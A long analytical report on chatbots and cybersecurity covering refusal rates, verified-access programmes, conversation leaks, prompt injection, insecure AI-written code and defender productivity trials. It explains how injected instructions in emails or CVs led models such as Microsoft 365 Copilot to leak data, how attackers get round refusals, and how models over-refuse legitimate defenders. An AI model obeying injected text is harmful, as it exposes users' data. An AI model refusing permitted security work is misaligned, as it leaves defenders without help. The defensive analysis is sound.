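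Models refused 30.5% of requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contained different requests, and those that mentioned exploits may well have been more sensitive, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. The models were reacting to more than forbidden words. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.827 when it had a numerical summary of each request's meaning, but 0.572 when its only input was whether the request contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation.

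The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of requests without that claim. Attackers often make the same claim, so the models may have learned to treat it as a warning sign. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave the claim out, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, although some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The rate reached 50% for requests with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, but the paper's other percentages imply that this group contained only about ten requests.

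The study used models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so its percentages are probably out of date. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

Researchers disagree about what models should do instead. Campbell and colleagues want them to take the user's intent and authority into account. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the technical content of a request and giving less weight to what users say about themselves. The framework considers how much the answer would contribute to an attack, its risk and technical complexity, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such help. This suits a chatbot that cannot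 check anyone's identity, since a criminal can easily claim to be a defender. But it gives criminals and legitimate users the same answer, which is unsatisfactory when the help requested is both very useful and very dangerous.

### Does a refusal stop anyone?

In the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them. Of that half, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which is about 16 people, or one in five of all participants with AI.

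Determined users can circumvent refusals. At the pace of the university hacking contest, three more messages would take only a few minutes, which is mostly an annoyance for someone with eight hours to spend on an attack. A novice who cannot tell what was wrong with a request may take longer or give up, but counting follow-ups does not show how many did.

RAND's volunteers also had permission to attack the systems, so they had nothing to fear from a refusal. A criminal might take a refusal as a sign that the provider is watching, and stop or go elsewhere. But criminals also have more to gain from persisting than the volunteers did.

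A better way to measure how much refusals limit misuse would be to randomly give some people a model that refuses and others the same model without refusals. Simply comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be misleading, because people who got further into an attack probably asked for more sensitive things and so met more refusals. Until someone runs a randomized trial, the most reasonable guess is that refusals delay people who know what they want and deter some who are only curious.

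### Screening, logs and bans

A user who keeps rewording a refused request also leaves a record of the attempts. Providers screen messages with classifiers, programs separate from the chatbot that label text as acceptable or suspicious. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, a fast classifier flags anything about cybersecurity or biology in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A second model then checks whether the answer would break OpenAI's rules and blocks it if so. Other classifiers monitor the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, and can pause an answer before it is finished.

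Google has built similar classifiers, called probes, for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes tests on requests related to cyberattacks. Probes take little computing power to run, and they worked best alongside a language model prompted to judge the text. New designs helped with long inputs, which had caused difficulty, but handling a wide range of material also required training on varied examples. The tests included conversations with several turns, which matter more for chatbots than for code completion because a harmful purpose may become clear only over many messages.

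Classifiers cannot detect what happens outside the chat, such as someone assembling malware from harmless-looking parts, as the Russian-speaking developer probably did. Human investigators are more likely to spot this because they can compare conversations across weeks and accounts and check who registered the accounts. But they often spot it only after the user has received the answer. They also see only part of an operation that uses several companies' models, a pattern OpenAI noted in February 2026.

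OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company can suspend any customer's access to its most capable cybersecurity models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. It also blocks individual suspicious requests from business customers who have an agreement that OpenAI will keep no record of their requests.

A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can give each of its users an identifier. OpenAI may then suspend only the flagged user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges it may occasionally flag legitimate research, and customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day suspension ends.

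For an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to move from restricting accounts to checking individual requests in most cases. This disrupts defenders less, since they lose one answer instead of a week's work, but it also disrupts attackers less. Even after a permanent ban, an attacker can open another account or switch to a different company.

### Models outside the provider's control

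All these measures require the request to pass through the provider's computers. People who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid them all, including refusals, which they can remove by retraining the model. If the leading open-weight models stay less than a year behind the closed ones, safeguards on a closed model can keep a new ability from attackers for about a year at best.

Attackers can also buy access to a commercial model through a reseller, which passes on their requests through its own account. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre linked this autumn's rise in attacks to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The provider can detect suspicious messages, but it knows only the reseller, which has no reason to identify its customers honestly.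 If the provider closes the account, the customers can find another reseller.

Chat services sold to criminals, such as WormGPT, provide access to a model for people who do not want to set one up themselves. A seller may offer an open-weight model with a chat window, or a commercial chatbot whose refusals the seller has found a way round, and buyers often cannot tell which they are getting. The difference matters because the provider of a commercial chatbot can still cut off the seller's access.

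Buyers also have to trust a criminal with their money and plans, and the Cambridge study of underground forums found little sign that buyers got much in return. These services therefore probably matter less than open-weight models and resold access, though satisfied customers may not post about them.

### Checking the customer

If the text of a request doesn't show whether it comes from an administrator or an intruder, a provider can try to find out who is asking. OpenAI began testing this approach in February, announcing it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It explained that models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working by themselves for hours or days. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as focusing less on what models can do and more on who gets access.

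OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how much a model's response can depend on the customer's status. OpenAI asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a defender might use to confirm that a repair works. GPT-5.5 refused and suggested safer checks under its normal settings, but wrote the demonstration under the settings for verified defenders. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would also try it on a live system. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable. The three versions differed mainly in what OpenAI allowed them to do, which depended on the user's account. Even verified defenders could not use GPT-5.5 to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

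In August, OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and gives access to the general model without the usual message screening. Daybreak Red gives access to specialised models for developing exploits and testing security. To compare the two levels, OpenAI wrote a set of requests about advanced attack techniques and counted how many each model completed.

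| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures, from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), measure both harmful compliance and wrongful refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98.5% of the requests, which is right if a criminal sends them but a mistake if an authorised tester does. Removing the screening made almost no difference, so the model's training was enough to block nearly all of these requests. But OpenAI chose the requests and counted whether the models answered them, so the figures don't measure how well refusals hold up against a persistent attacker.

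In September, OpenAI widely released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) rates as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave it stronger protections, but an attacker who got around them would gain much more than with earlier models.

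OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that followed in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, and that the other Red customers would get access within weeks. Researchers had used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Verified customers now get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals.

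Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, has three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws. Individuals can apply with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers exploit development and penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
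- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to monitor for misuse. At every access level, it forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also warns that approved users may still be refused help with work that their level allows.

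Google launched its Fairwind Program in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the programme had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that the company checks applicants' backgrounds and forbids them to share or resell access. Partners may give access only to their own security staff and must track its use. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google offered these defenders a version of Argon without its cybersecurity safeguards before other customers could use any version. Argon's successor in the programme, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to vetted defenders first, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*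 (Kovacs, 2026).

Verification identifies the customer, but an approved employee can still misuse the model, and a thief can take over an approved account. Since September, OpenAI has therefore required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys, small devices that prove the owner is present. Resale rules and limits on the number of users address the same risk.

Eligibility checks are hardest on small defenders. To apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a penetration testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, which rules out many people who work alone. The firm also needs separate approval to use that access for clients, even though all its work is for clients.

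In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, independent software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) objects that restricted access favours companies that can afford it. O'Shei argues that large firms get a head start, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software their products depend on do not, and will then have to deal with the flaws that other people's AI finds.

The companies have partly answered this objection. Anthropic invites open-source maintainers to apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. But volunteers with access still need time to check and repair hundreds of flaws. The companies also have a commercial reason to favour large customers. Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as part of OpenAI's effort to sell security tools to businesses,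 in a market that the research firm Gartner expects to reach $51.3 billion this year.

O'Shei does not oppose the restrictions, and he is right that their main benefit is time. The 948 Linux exploits were more than five times the number researchers had developed with GPT-5.6 Sol in a July study. If open-weight models reach the same level within a year, maintainers will have at most a year to repair the flaws, and everyone who runs Linux will have to install the repairs in that time.

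## What risks do chatbots create for the people who use them?

Chatbots can harm users who have no malicious intent. Users may type in secrets that later leak, connect a chatbot to an inbox where it may follow instructions in a stranger's email, or run faulty code that it wrote. Code-completion models already posed a version of each risk, but chatbots considerably increased the first two because people give them more information and more access. It is less clear whether the chat interface increases or reduces the risk from faulty code.

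### Secrets in the training data and secrets in the chat

The main worry with Codex was that it would reproduce other people's secrets. It was trained on public code from GitHub, where programmers sometimes leave passwords by mistake. In January 2022, Trend Micro's researchers got Codex to produce web addresses of datasets, the name of a real firmware developer, and what looked like login details for FedEx and DHL. The data had long been gone from those addresses, and the login details might have been expired, meant only for testing, or made up by the model.

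In 2021, OpenAI's researchers considered any secret in public code already compromised. A model might make such a secret easier to find, but it could not reveal anything that was not in its training data.

People also tell chatbots secrets. In March 2023, David C and Paul J of the NCSC explained that a model did not automatically learn from one person's question and repeat the contents to someone else, as many people feared, because developers trained the model before the public used it. But they said the provider could see each question, stored it, and would almost certainly use it at some point to develop the service. The provider's staff or contractors might read it. Hackers might steal it, though David C and Paul J thought it more likely that someone would make it public by accident.

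A provider's promise not to train on someone's chats does not cover the copies stored on its servers. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) also reports that many AI companies say they train their models on users' conversations, so a secret that someone types today could be stored and later enter the training data of a new model.

A question can be sensitive even if it contains no confidential data. David C and Paul J gave the example of a chief executive who asks how best to lay off an employee. They also warned that several questions from the same account can reveal more together than separately, and advised people not to ask a public chatbot anything that would cause problems if it became public. The advice is sound, but it rules out much of what people want from a chatbot. In February 2024, NCSC's *AI and cyber security* put more responsibility on developers, arguing that individual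 users should not bear the burden of using AI safely because they typically lack the expertise.

Code-completion tools that run on a provider's computers have to collect programmers' code to make suggestions, but chatbots collect a wider range of material from many more people. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that people who would type a few words into a search engine describe their symptoms or legal problems to a chatbot at length.

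### How conversations have leaked

On 20 March 2023, six days after the NCSC's warning, ChatGPT began showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in open-source software that ChatGPT used to fetch user information from temporary storage. Requests from different users took turns on a shared set of connections. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. Usually this produced an error, but if the leftover data was the type the second request expected, a user saw someone else's information. The leak began when OpenAI made a server change that caused many more cancellations.

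The bug may also have shown strangers the first message of a new conversation. It may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, though OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else. A bug like this could affect any website with user accounts, but it was more troubling in a chatbot because a list of conversation titles can reveal what someone has been worrying about.

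In 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results through a feature that worked as designed. Users could create a web link to a conversation and tick a box to let search engines find it. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called this a "short-lived experiment" and stressed that users had to opt in. OpenAI withdrew the option because it made accidental sharing too easy. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had listed more than 4,500 of the conversations, some of them highly personal. A year later, Nolan's (2026) *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* put the number at almost 100,000.

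Nolan describes a similar discovery in July 2026, when Reddit users found that a particular Google search brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a directory of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links, so a chat becomes discoverable only if someone shares its link. The search soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online for anyone who already had the link.

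Users had chosen to share these conversations, as both companies said, but someone who sends a link to a colleague does not necessarily expect to publish a web page. xAI had the same problem with its chatbot, Grok, which suggests that the leaks were due more to the design than to careless users. Providers could prevent most of these leaks by requiring recipients to log in.

Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues studied what people reveal in shared conversations in *Chatbot Confessions* (2026). In August 2025 they collected 102,627 conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini that search engines had listed and web archives had preserved. They removed the chatbots' answers, then used software to find items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, followed by a language model to find disclosures that depend on context. The model found privacy risks in 8,131 of the 100,342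 conversations analysed (8%). Personal identifiers accounted for 49% of the disclosures, locations for 40%, financial details for 4%, and health information and authentication data, such as access tokens, for 3% each.

The 8% figure is only a rough estimate. Three experts checked 200 of the conversations and found that the software had missed 31% of those with a privacy problem and wrongly flagged 14% of those without one. The checked sample was not typical, because if the software had wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless conversations in the whole collection, it would have flagged far more than 8% overall. The sample's error rates therefore cannot be used to correct the 8% figure. People also probably avoid sharing their most private chats, so unshared conversations may contain more privacy problems.

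Conversations of more than 15,000 characters were about 2.5 times as likely to have a privacy problem as shorter ones, and 60% of the disclosures in these long conversations came in the final quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may become less careful as a conversation goes on, which would be a risk of the chat format itself. But longer texts also have more room for disclosures, and the late disclosures could partly reflect how the researchers measured position. They divided the position of the message containing each disclosure by the total number of messages, so if someone pasted in a long document as their only message, everything in it could count as part of the final quarter.

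Many people reach a well-known model through a smaller company's app, which may be less secure. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a January 2026 leak from Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The app also kept messages on its own systems, where good security at OpenAI could not have protected them. A security researcher found that the app's developers had set up this storage incorrectly, and said the mistake gave him access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. In October, Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) reported that another AI service had exposed private chats and business documents.

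Some chatbot websites share users' conversations with other companies even without a security failure. Bekos and colleagues examined 42 chatbot sites, including some that specialise in health, law or education, and recorded what they sent to outside advertising and analytics companies. Half of the sites sent conversation titles, and nine sent the user's exact words. A substantial number also sent email addresses, which let the recipient link a conversation to a person.

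The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether AI services would leak them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that from July to November 2026 his team sent about two million prompts, each containing a unique secret such as a password. The team used each secret only once, with one provider, and controlled the systems where someone might try it, so any attempt to use a secret identified the service that had leaked it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and services that ignored settings meant to stop them from keeping any data.

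This method detects a leak only when someone tries to use a secret, so it misses people who only read or store stolen prompts, and the true number of leaks may be higher. But the test included resellers, so it does not measure how often the leading companies' own chatbots leak.

### Instructions hidden in other people's text

Leaks like these depend on mistakes or choices by the companies that hold the data, but prompt injection exploits the way the model itself processes text. When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a document, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document as a single text, and predicts what should come next. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to assess job applications,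 a candidate can hide an instruction in their CV to approve the application, and the model may follow it.

The text around a task could also make Codex's code worse. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers gave it programming problems preceded by three examples with solutions. When those solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex made more mistakes on the new problems, even if the researchers instructed it to write correct code. In principle, someone who could alter a programmer's files could have used this to make Codex's suggestions worse. But Codex only proposed code, and the programmer could read it before accepting it.

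Researchers named prompt injection in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, so the chat window did not create the weakness. The danger is fairly limited when a chatbot has no access to other material, because an attacker has to get a user to paste in harmful text, and the usual result is a misleading answer. The danger grows when the chatbot can read email, because anyone who knows the user's address can then send text that the model will read. If the chatbot can also search private files and send information out, the attacker may be able to steal data without the user doing anything.

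All of these conditions were present in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and documents. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains, the company Aim Security showed that Copilot could treat text in an attacker's email as instructions. Copilot then retrieved other information and included it in a web request that the attacker could observe. The victim did not have to click anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

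Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the flaw, calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The term means that researchers demonstrated the exploit in a product on sale, which is serious, but not that criminals used it.

Microsoft could close this route, but the NCSC doubts that anyone can remove the weakness that allows prompt injection. In August 2023, Martin R wrote in *Thinking about the security of AI systems* that no failsafe protection existed, and expected the risk to grow as companies connected models to other services. In December 2025, David C argued that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

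He bases his argument on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web page field meant for something else, such as a name. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it processes everything as text to continue. Developers can label outside material as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions in that material.

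A model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data might still learn to tell them apart very reliably, so the problem is not necessarily permanent. But an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A failure rate that would be acceptable for ordinary mistakes can therefore be much too high when someone is looking for failures.

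David C recommends limiting what a deceived model can do. He likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the company's files. This would block an attack like EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from looking up the stranger's order and drafting a reply, the kind of task that makes it useful. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, he advises against using a language model for that purpose.

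He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Developers built databases into many websites without first protecting them, and the attack became rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and the remedy is weaker than the one for SQL injection.

### Insecure code and misplaced trust

Users can also be harmed without an attacker, by relying on a bad answer. This problem is easiest to measure in code. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers asked Codex for code to set up two common forms of encryption, RSA and AES, and analysed about 30,000 samples. They counted RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits as clearly insecure. For AES, they looked for a setting called ECB, which leaves patterns visible because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. Codex's code frequently used insecure settings, and larger versions of the model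 showed no clear improvement.

These counts covered only the most obvious mistakes, so code that passed could still have been unsafe. The researchers thought Codex had learned unsafe practices from public code. A model that imitates typical code will reproduce its common mistakes, and making the model larger does not by itself teach it that the user wants better code.

Two early experiments tested whether people write less secure code with AI assistance. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, with or without an assistant based on Codex. Those who had the assistant wrote significantly less secure code, but were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. Students with AI suggestions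 produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without.

The interface might explain part of the difference. In the first study, people typed requests in a separate window and copied the answers, somewhat as they would with a chatbot, while in the second, suggestions appeared as they typed. But the tasks also differed. The first study included encryption and database queries, where an insecure solution can look as good and work as well as a secure one. Neither study tested the same tasks with both interfaces.

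Newer models still wrote a lot of insecure code in 2025. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 392 tasks of writing the server side of a web application. The researchers first checked whether each program worked, then tried to attack it. The best model produced a working program 62% of the time, and on average the researchers could exploit around half of each model's working programs. An ordinary user who tried out one of the exploitable programs would see that it worked and have no reason to suspect a flaw.

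Chatbots can also suggest software that is dangerous to install. Programmers rely heavily on packages, which are ready-made code that they download from public collections. Codex rarely suggested malicious packages in OpenAI's tests, but it would complete a misspelled name that a programmer had begun to type, even when the name had belonged to a fake package. In August 2023, Martin R reported that attackers seemed to be using language models to find good package names to imitate. If a chatbot invents a plausible name and an attacker publishes malware under it, a user can install the malware just by following the chatbot's advice, whereas with Codex the programmer usually had to make a mistake first.

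A chat interface could make people check code less carefully. Autocomplete typically offers a few lines to someone who is already writing a program, while a chatbot can give a complete program and a confident explanation to someone who cannot read code. Participants in the university hacking contest rarely rejected the assistant's suggestions. A wrong command had few consequences for them, so people may be more careful at work. But a person who cannot program has no real way to check the code, even if they are careful.

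Users can ask a chatbot to explain its code or look for security problems, which Codex's autocomplete did not encourage them to do. Perry and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into rewording their requests wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. This does not prove that rewording helped, since more skilled programmers may be both more sceptical and better at writing requests.

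Asking a chatbot to improve code can make the code less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, had a model revise code repeatedly and analysed 400 samples. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds, so the experiment resembles what happens when a user keeps asking for a better version without reading any of them. It is weaker evidence about users who ask the chatbot to look for a particular kind of flaw.

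A review's usefulness also depends on the model. In 2023, ChatGPT could not find the fault in Trend Micro's short program without the correct version for comparison. GPT-6 Astra, which can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, should be able to find many of the common mistakes in a beginner's website. That improvement comes from the model, but the chat window makes it easy for beginners to ask for a review. People who do not know that a working program can be insecure are still unlikely to ask. Providers could have the chatbot run the check automatically, which would fit the NCSC's view that users should not carry the burden of using AI safely.

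## What do defenders gain from conversational assistants?

Much of a defender's work is making sense of an unfamiliar warning, program or email and explaining it to someone else. Large organisations give this work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computers and networks for signs of attack. Software raises alerts, junior analysts decide which ones matter, and more experienced colleagues investigate those. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes analysts who get so many false alarms that they struggle to pick out real attacks, and cites industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide.

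Several of these tasks suit a dialogue. Suppose an analyst gets an alert that an accountant's laptop has run a long, unfamiliar command. The analyst can ask a chatbot what the command does, have it draft a search for the same command on other computers, and have it turn the findings into a report that a customer can understand. A trainee can ask why the command is suspicious without interrupting a colleague. Someone still has to notice when the chatbot's answers are wrong.

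### What analysts ask

The most complete record of real use comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 eSentire analysts asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned commands, and the analysts typically wanted to know what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, often as short as "make this better", and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns.

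About 70% of the analysts' exchanges ended after a single question, if each conversation counts as one exchange. These single questions made up 41% of all questions. The rest belonged to 532 conversations, three-quarters of which contained only two or three questions. When analysts asked a single question, they benefited from asking in plain language but did not use session context. In some of the longer conversations, they debugged scripts or learned about subjects such as authentication, where earlier messages help more.

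Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to understand evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. That may be partly because the model could hardly have judged how serious an incident was, since it had no access to eSentire's internal systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. One of the 45 volunteers asked about 600 questions, while 34 made little use of the tool. The researchers did not assess the quality of the answers, so the record shows what analysts thought worth asking but not whether they worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

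*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) tested report writing with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that AI wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts and AI worked together, the summaries could take less effort and be more readable and consistent. Omissions are a particular problem in summaries because people read them instead of the evidence. The 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) had a similar worry. They usually complained about false alarms, but as they delegated more to language models, they became more concerned about missing real attacks.

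### Microsoft's trials

Most of the controlled trials come from Microsoft, which sells the product they tested, Security Copilot. It combines a language model with an organisation's own security data. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), participants summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote a report and chose a response, with or without the assistant. A Microsoft marketing sheet, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, reports that 147 security professionals took part. Later Microsoft papers report a 23% saving in time, and quality improvements of 35% for novices and 7% for professionals. The four tasks closely match things the product was designed to do, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of an analyst's work.

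A second trial dealt with IT administration, which overlaps with security work. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, gave 181 freelancers tasks such as finding out why someone could not sign in. People with Copilot scored 6.97 points out of 11, about 35% more than the 5.18 scored by those without it, though they still missed more than a third of the points. They also took about 30% less time, after adjustment for the difference in accuracy.

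This trial gives some evidence about the interface because the comparison group could use other tools, and a quarter of that group said they had used another AI, mostly ChatGPT. Copilot's advantage probably came largely from its connection to the organisation's sign-in logs and device policies, which a separate chat window does not have. It helped most when people had to collect facts from several places and write an answer. On multiple-choice questions, the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. About half of the participants had at most a year's experience of managing devices, so experienced administrators might gain less, although Bono and Xu found no significant difference by experience.

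Neither trial took place during real attacks. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using data from 95,522 incidents. In the third month after adoption, Copilot users closed incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group. The difference was not significant in the first two months and only just reached significance in the third. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the third month from almost no time saved to roughly 50%.

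The researchers acknowledge that an organisation might buy Copilot when its security budget grows, and that the larger budget might also pay for more analysts. They measured only how quickly analysts closed incidents, so a team that closes incidents faster because it trusts a mistaken summary would look more productive in this data.

In Microsoft's research, the largest gains come from an agent that sorts suspicious emails, not from a chatbot. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found that analysts who had the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. Part of the benefit came from how the agent ordered the queue, which requires no conversation. There is little independent evidence on speed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a 2023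 study in which a chat-style assistant shortened investigations by 37%, but notes the study's limited scale.

### The reverse-engineering experiment

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Defenders do this to study malware and to look for flaws in software they did not write. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues tested whether AI helps with this work. They first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering, then recorded 48 of them, half experts and half novices, for a total of 109 hours. The novices had about two years' experience on average and the experts six.

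Each participant studied two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. One program was a server that gave an administrator special powers, and the other stored encrypted files. Participants used a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something resembling source code, but they could not run the programs. In the program with AI, they could right-click on a function (a section of code that does one job) and ask the AI to summarise it, identify it, rename it, rename its variables, look for vulnerabilities or explain a standard library function. They could also type their own questions into a chat box. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

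Afterwards, participants explained how each program worked. Two researchers scored each explanation out of eight and divided the score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% before rounding. Their rate with AI was not significantly different from the experts' rate. Experts improved only slightly with AI, and not significantly.

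The doubling is impressive, but the measure has weaknesses. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and someone who scored two points in 20 minutes had the same rate as someone who scored eight in 80. Five of the 16 points available across the two programs were for recognising well-known algorithms, such as standard methods of encryption, which AI was especially good at. Its names for functions containing such algorithms were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Novices may therefore have caught up partly because the scoring rewarded a task that AI does well. With only 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference also does not establish that novices with AI were as good as experts.

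The free-form chat contributed little to these results. Participants made only 75 of their 1,517 AI requests, about 5%, through the chat box. They asked for 625 summaries and 615 new names for functions or variables. Three sequences of actions were associated with a higher rate of understanding. In all three, a built-in feature summarised or renamed something, and the participant then made a change by hand. In the most common sequence, the participant read a summary and then renamed the function.

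About 41% of the chat questions were about things the features did not cover, such as what a search pattern meant. Most of the others were requests for something a feature already offered, such as an explanation of a library function. Basque and colleagues consider the chance to ask clarifying questions important, but they did not link it to better understanding. Everyone with AI had both the chat box and the features, so the experiment cannot show how novices would have done with chat alone.

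In the university hacking contest, novices often left out information the assistant needed. The built-in features removed this difficulty because the researchers had written the requests in advance and the software added the relevant code, so a novice only had to choose a feature. The models still had to follow instructions, but users usually didn't have to hold a conversation with them.

The AI also did some harm:

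- Three participants reported a serious memory flaw that did not exist, after the AI had suggested it. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned.
- People who used the vulnerability feature more tended to understand the programs less. This may partly be because people who were stuck turned to it.
- With AI, experts went from 54 recovered names, comments and other labels to 84, and novices from 41 to 67. The labels that people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but the AI's labels were not, so many of them may have been clutter.
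- Experts with AI were much faster on four functions containing standard algorithms, but much slower on two that the programs' authors had designed themselves.

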